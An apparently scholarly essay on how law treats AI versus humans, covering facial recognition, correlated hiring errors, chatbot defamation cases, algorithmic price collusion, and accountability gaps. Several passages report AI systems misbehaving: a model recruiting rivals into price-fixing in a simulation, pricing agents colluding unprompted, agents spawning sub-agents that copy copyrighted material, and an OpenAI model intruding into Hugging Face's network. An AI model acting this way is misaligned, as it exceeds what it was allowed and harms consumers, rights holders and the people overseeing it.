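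The prohibition has applied since February 2025, but the Act, which the EU amended in 2026, will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The prohibition's exceptions allow some real deployments. Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) reported that Italian politicians were arguing about facial recognition and the Act in July 2026. By the start of October, Italy had switched the technology on, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026), and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance. The legality of Italy's deployment depends on whether each use fits an exception and has the required approval.

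The AI Act is less strict about searching recorded footage than live footage. It classes searches of recordings as "high-risk" and allows them with safeguards. Scale would be an odd reason for this distinction, because software can search a month of recordings about as easily as a live feed, and in *Carpenter* the US Supreme Court treated the power to look backwards as a reason for more protection. A better reason is that officers can go after someone within seconds of a live match, which leaves little time to notice that the software has confused two faces.

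### When small harms add up

Mistaken matches also show how a low error rate can produce a lot of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer and a camera system each wrongly pick out one person in every 10,000 they look at. An officer who studies 500 faces a day will make a mistake about once every 20 days. A system that checks 200,000 faces a day will make 20 mistakes daily. The system is no worse than the officer at recognising faces, but a city that installs it needs a procedure for people the police stop by mistake, which it might have managed without before.

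Sometimes each harm is so small that no victim will complain. In another invented case, a billing chatbot overcharges two million customers by $3 each. The company gains $6 million, but hardly anyone would go to court over $3. A clerk who made the same mistake with 40 customers would cost them $120 in total, and the law could reasonably leave the matter to the clerk's manager.

The law has ways to deal with small harms that add up, whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Customers in many countries can sue as a group, and a regulator can order a company to repay everyone. Such harms are therefore a good reason to make someone responsible for counting them, but a weaker reason for a duty that applies only to machines. A bank can also overcharge two million people if its staff all follow the same faulty instructions.

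Harms to privacy can also accumulate for a single person, and the total can be worse than the separate harms added together. McCubbin (2018), in *Summary*, discusses the "mosaic theory", on which pieces of data gathered over time reveal more together than separately. An observer learns little from one hospital visit, but a good deal from weekly visits to the same hospital followed by a trip to a lawyer who drafts wills. A neighbour may see one of these trips, but a system that records all of them can connect them.

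One weakness of the mosaic theory is that it seems to leave short periods of tracking unprotected. Sotomayor addressed this in *Jones*, pointing out that a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private, and the court in *Chatrie* relied on her answer. So accumulation makes many intrusions worse, but a small number of them isn't necessarily harmless.

### The same mistake everywhere

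Copies of one AI system can do harm even if the system makes no more mistakes than the people it replaces. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects qualified applicants 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million (0.2^10). If all ten use one model with the same 20% error rate, and it makes the same decision about her each time, the chance is 20%.

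Whether ten employers decide independently or share a model, each wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, so a qualified person who applies to all ten can expect two wrongful rejections on average. Sharing a model changes how those rejections are distributed. Among a million qualified applicants, probably none would be rejected by all ten independent employers. Employers sharing a model would all reject the same 200,000 people and make no mistakes about the other 800,000. An inspector who checked one employer at a time would find no difference between the two cases.

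A little variety makes it much less likely that every employer rejects the same qualified applicant. If five of the ten employers share the model and the other five decide independently, all ten reject a qualified applicant about once in 16,000 cases.

Human employers' mistakes aren't independent either, so the example makes them look better than they are. Recruiters read the same advice and share many of the same prejudices. In a town where every employer refused to hire Catholics, a Catholic applicant would have been rejected everywhere, even without software. Laws against discrimination are partly a response to correlated human error. But they protect people only on listed grounds, such as religion or race, while a model might reject everyone with some unlisted trait, such as an unusual CV layout.

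Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary algorithms are objectionable because of their scale. An employer who rejects an applicant for a silly reason does her limited harm, since she can apply elsewhere. If many employers adopt the same silly reason, they can exclude her from much of the job market.

Some evidence suggests that different AI systems fail in the same cases. *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. It found that every available system failed for some of the same people, and that improving individual systems rarely made this less common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening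 task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

This makes it harder to solve the problem by telling employers to buy from different suppliers. The study doesn't show that real employers are rejecting the same people in large numbers, which would depend on how they use the models and how often a person overrules the results. The models in the study are now old, but the result about accuracy gives little reason to expect that better models will make the problem disappear.

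Shared systems have an advantage too, because a developer can correct all the copies at once, which nobody can do with ten thousand recruiters. A duty to find and correct shared mistakes requires more of a developer than the law requires of any individual recruiter, but the developer can also achieve much more by complying.

### Duties with a fixed cost

Some duties cost about the same however many decisions they cover. If a fairness audit of job applicant selection costs $50,000 (again an invented figure), that is five cents per decision for a model that makes a million decisions and $2,500 per decision for a manager who makes 20. The manager's cost per decision might be more than they spend on everything else in the hiring process.

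An audit of the manager would also reveal less. A manager who wrongly rejects a fifth of qualified applicants will on average reject four out of 20, but could easily reject two or six by chance, so the auditor couldn't tell a careful manager from a careless one. With a model, the auditor can submit thousands of invented applications, change one detail at a time and see how the decisions change. So it can make sense to impose a duty to audit on a firm that uses AI for hiring, as some laws do, but not on a restaurant owner who interviews three waiters.

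This argument depends on volume, though, and AI systems don't always make many decisions. If the restaurant owner uses one to choose among 20 applicants, an audit would still cost $2,500 per decision. The law could avoid this by placing the duty on the developer, which can audit the model once and spread the cost over all its customers. That works only if customers use the model roughly as the auditor tested it. An audit also goes out of date when the model changes. A developer that released a new version every month might need 12 audits a year, which would cost 60 cents per decision for a model that makes a million decisions a year. That may still be reasonable for decisions about jobs, but not for recommending songs.

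### Should the law count acts instead?

Critics of machine-specific duties can accept nearly all of this and still object that large human organisations also act at scale. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 90,000 full-time staff and even more informants, and it watched a large part of the population without facial recognition. If scale is the problem, they can argue, the law should impose the duty on anyone who exceeds a set volume, whether they use people or machines.

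Some legal duties already apply only above a certain scale. US federal law makes it a crime to use certain deceptive methods to send "multiple" commercial emails, which it defines as more than 100 in a day, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. The same limits apply whether people or a program send the emails. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including a duty to assess the risks they create for society.

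The EU's ban on live facial recognition has no scale threshold, so a police force can break it with a single camera. A law can also both target AI and set a scale threshold. California's AI Transparency Act covers only developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users.

When harm grows steadily with the number of acts, as with unwanted emails or small overcharges, a duty that applies above a set number of acts is fairer than one that applies only to machines. The rule on automated calls covers a plumber's AI assistant but not a call centre staffed by people, and a threshold avoids both faults.

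But thresholds also create problems, and the Supreme Court described some of them in *Chatrie* when it refused to exempt short periods of tracking. The court asked whether police who could get six hours of someone's location data without a warrant could request the hours from 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30, and whether state and federal investigators could each have six hours. Companies could similarly split up their calls or emails to stay under a threshold. Legislators can write rules against this, but those rules make the threshold more complicated.

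A threshold also works badly when the danger comes from what someone could do at any moment. Suppose the law let the police scan 1,000 faces a day without permission. They could keep cameras all over a city and switch them on for the first 1,000 people to arrive at a protest. The police would scan few people, but everyone thinking of attending would know they might be among them. The law can reasonably name the technology here, because hardly any human activity has the same effect and the police know whether they are using it. But such a rule can't be the only limit on surveillance, because a state can also watch people without the technology, as the Stasi did with its informants.

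Correlated error makes it hard to decide whose acts to count. Suppose 100 employers each use the same model to screen 300 applicants a year. A law that applied only to employers making more than 1,000 automated decisions a year would miss all of them, although the model had made 30,000. To cover them, the law would have to count decisions by model instead of by employer. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act has used a similar idea since 1970. It places duties on agencies that supply reports about people to lenders and employers, including a duty to investigate disputed entries. The Act applies whether a clerk or a computer compiled the report, because a mistake in one agency's file can reach every lender who buys the report.

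## Intent: rules that depend on a state of mind

Many legal duties depend on someone's state of mind, and these can fail when a machine takes over a person's job. Suppose a newspaper columnist writes that a senator took bribes, knowing that he didn't. In the United States, the senator can sue her for defamation, and normally her newspaper too, because employers are liable for what employees do in their work. Now suppose the newspaper replaces her with a language model, which invents the same story. The senator's reputation suffers just as much, but he may have nobody he can sue successfully.

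The obstacle is the "actual malice" rule, which requires public figures suing for defamation in the United States to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The columnist knew, but the newspaper's staff may not have read the model's story before it appeared, and the US Supreme Court has held that failing to check a story isn't reckless by itself. It doesn't help the senator if the model somehow "knew" the truth. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), discussing a suit against Google, explains that the legal test is what the company knew, not what its AI knew.

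In such cases the machine's owner starts with a lighter duty than an employer of people, so a new duty on AI may only restore parity. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by human writers, and that excusing it when an AI wrote them would be "a massive handout". This argument is a little too simple, since the law excuses many human errors too. But he is right about the incentive. If software costs less than a writer and also removes the liability, the law gives firms a further financial reason to replace writers.

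### Risky agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a general way to close the gap in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They start from the view that AI programs, or at least current ones, don't have intentions as humans do. They compare a program to an agent that acts for someone else and creates risks for third parties. They argue that the law should hold the people behind the program to objective standards, which compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant was thinking.

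Some legal rules already don't depend on what a person actually thought. A driver who sincerely believed he was being careful is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down. Courts read a contract according to what a reasonable person would take the words to mean. Connecticut recognises contracts between two computer programs even if no human knew the terms.

Ayres and Balkin would extend this approach in two ways. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. And where a rule requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain or use an AI program would be liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Where the law already holds people to reasonable care or a higher standard, that standard would still apply. For example, a firm that used AI to do the work of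 a trustee would still owe its clients the highest standard of care.

In defamation cases, they would treat a language model as a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. A journalist is supposed to investigate before publishing, whereas a language model predicts text in response to a prompt. A court would ask whether the developer chose its training material carefully, tested the model, filtered harmful output and kept the safeguards up to date. Warning users would not excuse a careless design. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would owe a duty suited to its role. Users who publish a model's output would have to take reasonable steps to check it.

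This would roughly restore parity for private individuals, who can generally win a defamation case in the United States by proving negligence. But if the senator sued, the developer would be liable for carelessness, while the columnist would be liable only if she knew her story was false or was reckless about it. Holding the developer to a stricter standard needs a justification beyond restoring parity.

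Ayres and Balkin say the law tolerates careless falsehoods about public figures to protect people's liberty to speak, and because fear of a lawsuit might keep them from saying true things. An AI program has no liberty to speak and doesn't fear lawsuits.

The program's developer can be afraid of lawsuits, though, and might respond by stopping its models from discussing politicians' misconduct at all. Something similar has happened on a small scale. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names (Edwards, 2024). One was the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue its developer, OpenAI, over ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison. The block also stopped ChatGPT from saying anything true about him or anyone else with his name.

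Ayres and Balkin accept that free speech protects listeners as well as speakers, but reply that the standard of protection is generally the same from either side. The law doesn't excuse a malicious libel, they point out, because some people might want to hear it. That reply works for malicious libels, but not for accurate statements that a company suppresses because it fears liability. The Supreme Court created the actual malice rule in a case against the New York Times, also a company, whose readers would have lost out if the paper had become too cautious. The case for a lower standard is stronger if it rests on what developers can do to prevent errors than if it rests on the fact that software can't be intimidated.

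Other scholars would keep the idea of intention. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. It draws on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. This approach seems to suit fraud better than defamation, because an agent that lies to a customer to get paid behaves as if it has a purpose, while a chatbot that makes up a criminal accusation when summarising a document usually doesn't.

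Even a negligence standard might make chatbots too risky to offer, and firms may be unable to foresee what false statements their models will generate. Both problems have now come up in court.

### False statements about real people

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, an American journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT's summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board and knew that ChatGPT made things up, established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Walters still sued OpenAI.

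The Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, on three separate grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters had no recoverable damages. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, finds the result hard to dispute on these facts, because the only person who received the statement soon decided it was false.

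The ruling on fault matters more for future cases. The court treated Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice, but it also held that he would have lost under the negligence standard. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge replied that a publisher isn't negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise, the judge wrote, an AI developer could not operate a large language model at all without being liable for its errors, "no matter the care it took" (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog).

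This over-deterrence objection is a good argument against strict liability, but it doesn't defeat Ayres and Balkin's proposal, which requires only reasonable care. Their proposal might not have helped Walters either, because he offered no evidence about what a more careful developer would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to prevent such errors, and Walters didn't challenge this. Eric Goldman's blog notes that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it. Ayres and Balkin's comparison with product design would help here, since a court could ask whether a safer design was worth its cost even if no competitor had adopted one.

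Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a better case. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Some said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. The claims came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, and Wolf River says that none of the pages cited in those summaries contained the accusation.

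Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. One customer had cancelled a $150,000 contract despite the chief executive's assurances, and the company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) argues that the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because of these losses and because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure. Wolf River should therefore need to prove only negligence, so the gap in the actual malice rule may not matter. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not consider whether Google was at fault.

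Public figures can sometimes establish that a company knew about an error by reporting it themselves. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he began complaining to Google in 2023 that its AI tools were making up accusations about him, and that its legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements, including false accusations of rape and a false claim that he shot a man in the leg.

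A Delaware judge refused to dismiss Starbuck's case in July 2026. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, explains that when the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must prove actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. In Starbuck's case, the people who police Google's AI output might have received the letters and done nothing. Starbuck still has to prove this, because the judge asked only whether it was possible. At that stage, a Delaware court assumes that a complaint is true.

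The opinion also addresses Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI produced an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google asked the judge to disregard this output and infer that manipulative prompts had produced it. The judge let the allegation stand for now, since nobody had yet shown what information the AI had about its own design. The output would be poor evidence at trial, because a language model can generate a false account of its makers' motives as easily as a false criminal record.

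Notice works only for errors that are likely to recur. A company that knows its model calls a man a murderer can try to block that claim, but the model may make a different false claim about him next month. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews said in 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and in September 2026 called him a former drug "kingpin". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge let part of his case proceed that month and that he filed an amended complaint in October. He too must prove actual malice and relies on his complaints to Google. If a court decides that notice of one error is notice only of that error, the company could keep making new false claims about him and blocking each one after he complains, without ever being liable.

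A court in Munich avoided most of this difficulty in 2026. In January, a search for a German publisher's name together with the word for "scam" returned an AI Overview that began by answering yes. It then linked the publisher to unrelated companies that trick people into subscriptions. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the first source the overview cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher. The publisher's lawyer complained on 2 February, and a search on 10 February still produced similar text.

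German courts have usually held search engines liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend that rule to AI Overviews because the overviews have their own wording and structure and, above all, because the ones in this case contained claims found in none of the sources. The victims couldn't sue the cited websites for statements those websites never made, so the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements. It granted an injunction on 28 May that forbids Google to repeat most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

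An injunction of this kind doesn't require proof that the defendant knew a statement was false or was careless about it, though a claim for damages would require fault. The court put the burden on Google to show that damaging factual claims were true. The injunction is interim relief (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

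The ruling mostly treats Google as it would treat a publisher with human writers, but it is harsher on machine output in one respect. German law strongly protects opinions, even unfounded ones, and the court classed the claim about the publisher's dubious reputation as an opinion. But it gave that opinion less weight, partly because an algorithm had produced it and no person held it as a conviction. In the United States, the lack of a human state of mind can protect a company from liability where the rule punishes a guilty mind. Here it weakened Google's defence, because the German rule protects sincere opinions. Both results are reasonable applications of existing rules.

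The courts in Georgia and Munich also disagreed about how far readers can be expected to doubt an AI's answer. The Georgia court relied on a journalist's familiarity with ChatGPT and on the warnings he had seen. Google made a similar argument in Munich, but the court held that casual readers may take a self-contained answer at face value, and added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. Tedone expects the Georgia reasoning to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. Defamation law protects the person described, not the reader, so whether a firm should also owe its users a duty of truthfulness is a separate question.

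The Munich court has the better answer on foreseeability. Google can't predict which false accusation its system will make next, but it can compare a summary with the cited pages before showing it. This answer doesn't extend to a chatbot that generates text without retrieving sources, because there may be no page to compare the text with.

The cost could still be high. Schneier calculates that if AI Overviews are wrong 10% of the time, more than five trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 false summaries every second. That figure overstates the problem, since not every search produces an overview and most errors defame nobody. Still, an order to stop repeating a particular falsehood is easier to defend than automatic damages for every falsehood. Reasonable care is a sensible standard for damages, as long as victims can learn enough about a model's design to prove that it was careless.

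### Matching prices without an agreement

Two petrol stations face each other across a road. One raises its price by five cents, and the other sees the sign and does the same. Each owner expects the other to match any price cut, so both keep their prices high. Their customers pay more, much as they would if the owners had met and fixed the price, but the owners have usually broken no antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and courts have long held that parallel pricing alone doesn't meet that description. European law likewise requires some form of coordination between firms.

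One reason is that it is hard to say what the owners should have done instead. A court can order them to stop meeting, but it can't sensibly order them to set prices without thinking about each other. Another is that parallel prices often have innocent causes, such as a rise in the price of oil. Courts therefore look for communication, which is better evidence of an agreement than parallel prices.

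If two pricing programs learn to keep prices high without communicating, their owners escape liability. Unlike in the senator's case, human managers who did the same would escape it too. A ban on such programs would therefore hold AI to a stricter rule than humans.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs could learn this behaviour in a simulated market. Each firm used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how profitable each price is in each situation and updates the estimates by trial and error. The programs could see the prices from the previous round but couldn't send each other messages, and nobody instructed them to collude. The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

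profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly would. For example, if a firm would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, a profit of $185 is a gain of 0.85. With two firms, the gain was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, still well above the competitive level.

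High prices alone could mean that the programs had merely failed to learn to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices gradually returned to their earlier levels over the next several rounds. Each program had learned to make price cuts unprofitable for the other, which is how human cartels deter their members from undercutting one another.

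The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market that hardly changed. That is longer than any shop could wait, but language models can do it much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and small changes to the prompt made a large difference. Prices were higher when the prompt included a warning not to undermine profitability than when it included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The models' written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. An owner could easily write the prompt that led to higher prices without any thought of collusion.

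Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because firms rarely announce that they have started using pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which German petrol stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition, though the researchers couldn't observe the programs directly.

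Newer agents can also talk to each other. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited three competitors into a price-fixing arrangement while running a simulated vending-machine business. This is much easier to handle under antitrust law, because messages proposing a fixed price are ordinary evidence of an agreement. A company is liable when its human sales manager fixes prices, even if head office had forbidden it, and the same should hold when its AI agent does.

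### Harrington's case for a special ban

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the law should forbid some pricing programs even though people may lawfully price the same way. Collusion is harmful, he argues, because each firm follows a strategy that rewards the others for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting prices. The law forbids the communication that managers usually need to coordinate these strategies, rather than the strategies themselves, because a court can't observe a strategy in a human manager's head.

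Pricing programs may not need to communicate to collude, so the usual evidence may never exist. But a program's strategy is in its code, and an investigator can read the code or, if it is too complicated, feed the program invented market data and watch what it does. For instance, she could simulate a rival's price cut and see whether the program retaliates and then returns to a high price. Harrington therefore proposes that the law list forbidden properties of pricing programs and ban the use of programs that have them, whether or not anyone intended to collude.

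This reason for an asymmetric rule is unusual because it assumes only that courts can prove and correct what machines do, not that machines do more harm than people. It is legitimate if the law leaves people alone because proof is difficult, and that is a large part of why it does. It also partly answers the worry about remedies, since a court can order a firm to change its program and test whether the firm has done so, but can't order a manager to forget about her competitors.

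The list is hard to write because a program that cuts its price whenever a competitor does may be punishing the competitor or competing in a way that benefits customers. Harrington recognises this and suggests using simulated markets to find properties that distinguish the two. Language models make the task harder because a phrase in the prompt may change their pricing strategy, so an investigator would have to test the prompts the firm actually uses. Until someone finds a reliable test, the ban could deter firms from using software that lowers prices.

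The rule also needn't mention machines. A supermarket chain might give its branch managers a written manual telling them to answer any rival's price cut with a week of deeper cuts and then return to the old price. An investigator could read the manual just as she could read code. Harrington's argument depends on the strategy existing in a form that others can inspect, so the ban could cover any fixed pricing strategy of that kind.

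### California and New York

Recent laws have mostly dealt with the easier problem of competitors that use the same pricing tool. These laws followed complaints about RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using other landlords' data, some of it private.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits both using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade and coercing someone into adopting the prices it recommends. Because the law covers only shared tools, it would not apply to two shops whose separate programs learned to match each other's prices. Competitors that use the same program break the law only if there is a conspiracy or coercion.

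The law also makes antitrust complaints easier to bring in California. Claimants must still allege a plausible conspiracy, but they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This change also applies when humans set the prices. Because "any methodology" can count as a common pricing algorithm, a consultant's spreadsheet could count too. California has mostly regulated the sharing of a pricing method, whether a person or a machine carries it out.

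New York's law, in force since December 2025, is narrower, applying only to rented homes, but stricter within that market. It covers software that collects data on rents or lease terms from two or more landlords or property managers, analyses the data and recommends rents or terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations breaks the law, even without contact with other landlords. RealPage sued on free-speech grounds in November 2025 to block the law.

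New York thus removes the need to prove a real agreement but still requires proof of the landlord's state of mind. Its law is also aimed at shared tools, but the definition doesn't require two landlords to use the same software, so it might cover a landlord's own program that gathers several competitors' advertised rents. It would not cover a program that learned to keep rents high from its own landlord's vacancies alone. The law also doesn't apply to petrol stations or supermarkets, and neither state has adopted anything like Harrington's ban for them.

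## Accountability: who answers when no person chose the act

If an estate agent hides a rotten roof beam from a buyer, the buyer may sue her, her neighbours may hear about it, she may lose her licence if she needs one, and she may go to prison if she lied to close the sale. She can foresee these sanctions, so they also give her a reason to refuse if her boss tells her to keep quiet about the beam.

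Hardly any of this applies to an AI agent that handles the sale instead. It has no money to pay damages and no neighbours to face, and it can't be imprisoned. A court or regulator can order its owner to switch it off, which is a bit like revoking a licence and protects the next buyer. But the prospect of being switched off can't be relied on to keep the agent honest.

The firms behind the agent are easier to penalise. The deployer, here the estate agency, can have to pay damages, lose customers or lose its licence, and the developer faces much the same risks. US courts have accepted for more than a century that a corporation can commit a crime, but a corporation can't be imprisoned. *Operational Agency* notes that scholars still argue about whether fines can punish or deter one. Managers can go to prison, but usually only for what they did or knew about. So when software replaces the estate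 agent, the agency still has reasons to behave well, but the sale no longer passes through anyone with a personal reason to refuse it.

### The responsibility gap

A "responsibility gap" exists when a machine causes harm that we would blame a person for causing, but nobody behind the machine could predict or control its behaviour well enough to deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004, arguing that the maker of a machine that keeps learning can't, even in principle, predict what it will do later.

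*Operational Agency* gives a newer example. A user makes a lawful request, asking an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material for the report. Nobody can sue the agents. The user didn't choose the copying, didn't know about it and had no practical way to supervise it, so each of the usual routes to liability for infringement looks doubtful. The developer can reply that it offers a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

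One answer is that the accountability gap is overstated, because a firm always chose to deploy the system, decided what it could access and expected to benefit from it. If the firm couldn't predict what an agent would do, that was a reason not to give it the company's bank password. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Jack Nelson, a software company's security chief, who compares such a firm to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock the cage. The owner didn't intend what the tiger did but is still responsible for leaving the cage unlocked.

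In 2024 New York City launched a chatbot, MyCity, which told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar 2026) reports that people were puzzled about who was legally responsible, since nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to give those answers. But negligence law generally requires a defendant to have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not its details, and the city clearly should have checked the chatbot's answers.

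Holding the deployer responsible works less well for blame than for compensation, because choosing to deploy a system is not the same as choosing everything it does. If a delivery company's drunk driver kills a cyclist, the company may have to pay, but we mostly blame the driver. If an AI system kills the cyclist, there may be nobody who deserves more than mild blame. A court can still award damages in that case, but it usually can't convict anyone of a serious crime.

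There may also be cases where no firm chose the act. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Farrar explains that they borrow their categories from medieval English animal law. MyCity is classed as a Pomeranian and a system that drives a car as a pit bull, and both have owners. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is more like a fox, which people mostly tolerate. A dangerous system that nobody controls is a wolf. Somebody presumably made a choice before control was lost, but that person may be untraceable or penniless, or may have acted reasonably.

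### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline required passengers to apply before flying, so it refused to pay, and said he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which ruled in February 2024.

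*Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Low, 2024) quotes a passage recording Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". So the airline was trying to escape responsibility for its human staff as well. The tribunal summarized the argument as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the case is famous because that wording is attributed to Air Canada.

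The tribunal found the airline's argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was just a part of the website. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, explains that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls this a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, so the case is a weak precedent despite its fame.

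Moffatt would probably also have won if a human clerk had carelessly misinformed him, but for a different reason. The airline would have had to pay for the clerk's mistake even if it had trained the clerk well. With the chatbot, the tribunal asked whether the airline itself had been careful. On that reasoning, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case, even though the passenger had lost just as much money.

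### The defence that California abolished

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cited Air Canada as an example of a defendant who tried this defence, but found none who had succeeded with it.

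Defendants keep all their other defences. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Business groups had worried that the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that legislators added this clarification in September 2025. Claimants must still prove every element of their case.

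Suppose a bookkeeping firm's AI agent deletes a client's tax records. The firm can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that the client had told the agent to clear out old files, that a disk failure had already destroyed the records, or that no careful firm would have expected the deletion. The last argument comes close to the forbidden defence, because evidence that the agent acted autonomously is often also evidence that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Courts can separate the two by asking whether the firm could have foreseen the general kind of harm. An agent with permission to delete files may well delete the wrong ones, even if nobody could have predicted which.

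AB 316 is a mildly asymmetric rule. A homeowner who hires an independent plumber often isn't liable for the plumber's mistakes and can say, in effect, that the plumber acted on her own, but a homeowner who uses an AI agent can't say that about the agent. The difference is reasonable because the victim can sue the plumber but not the agent.

AB 316 doesn't help where a rule requires a mental element. In July 2026, an OpenAI model entered the network of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, this would probably have broken US hacking law if a human had done it, but the position is much less clear when no individual directed the intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a nonprofit sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law and relied on AB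 316. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

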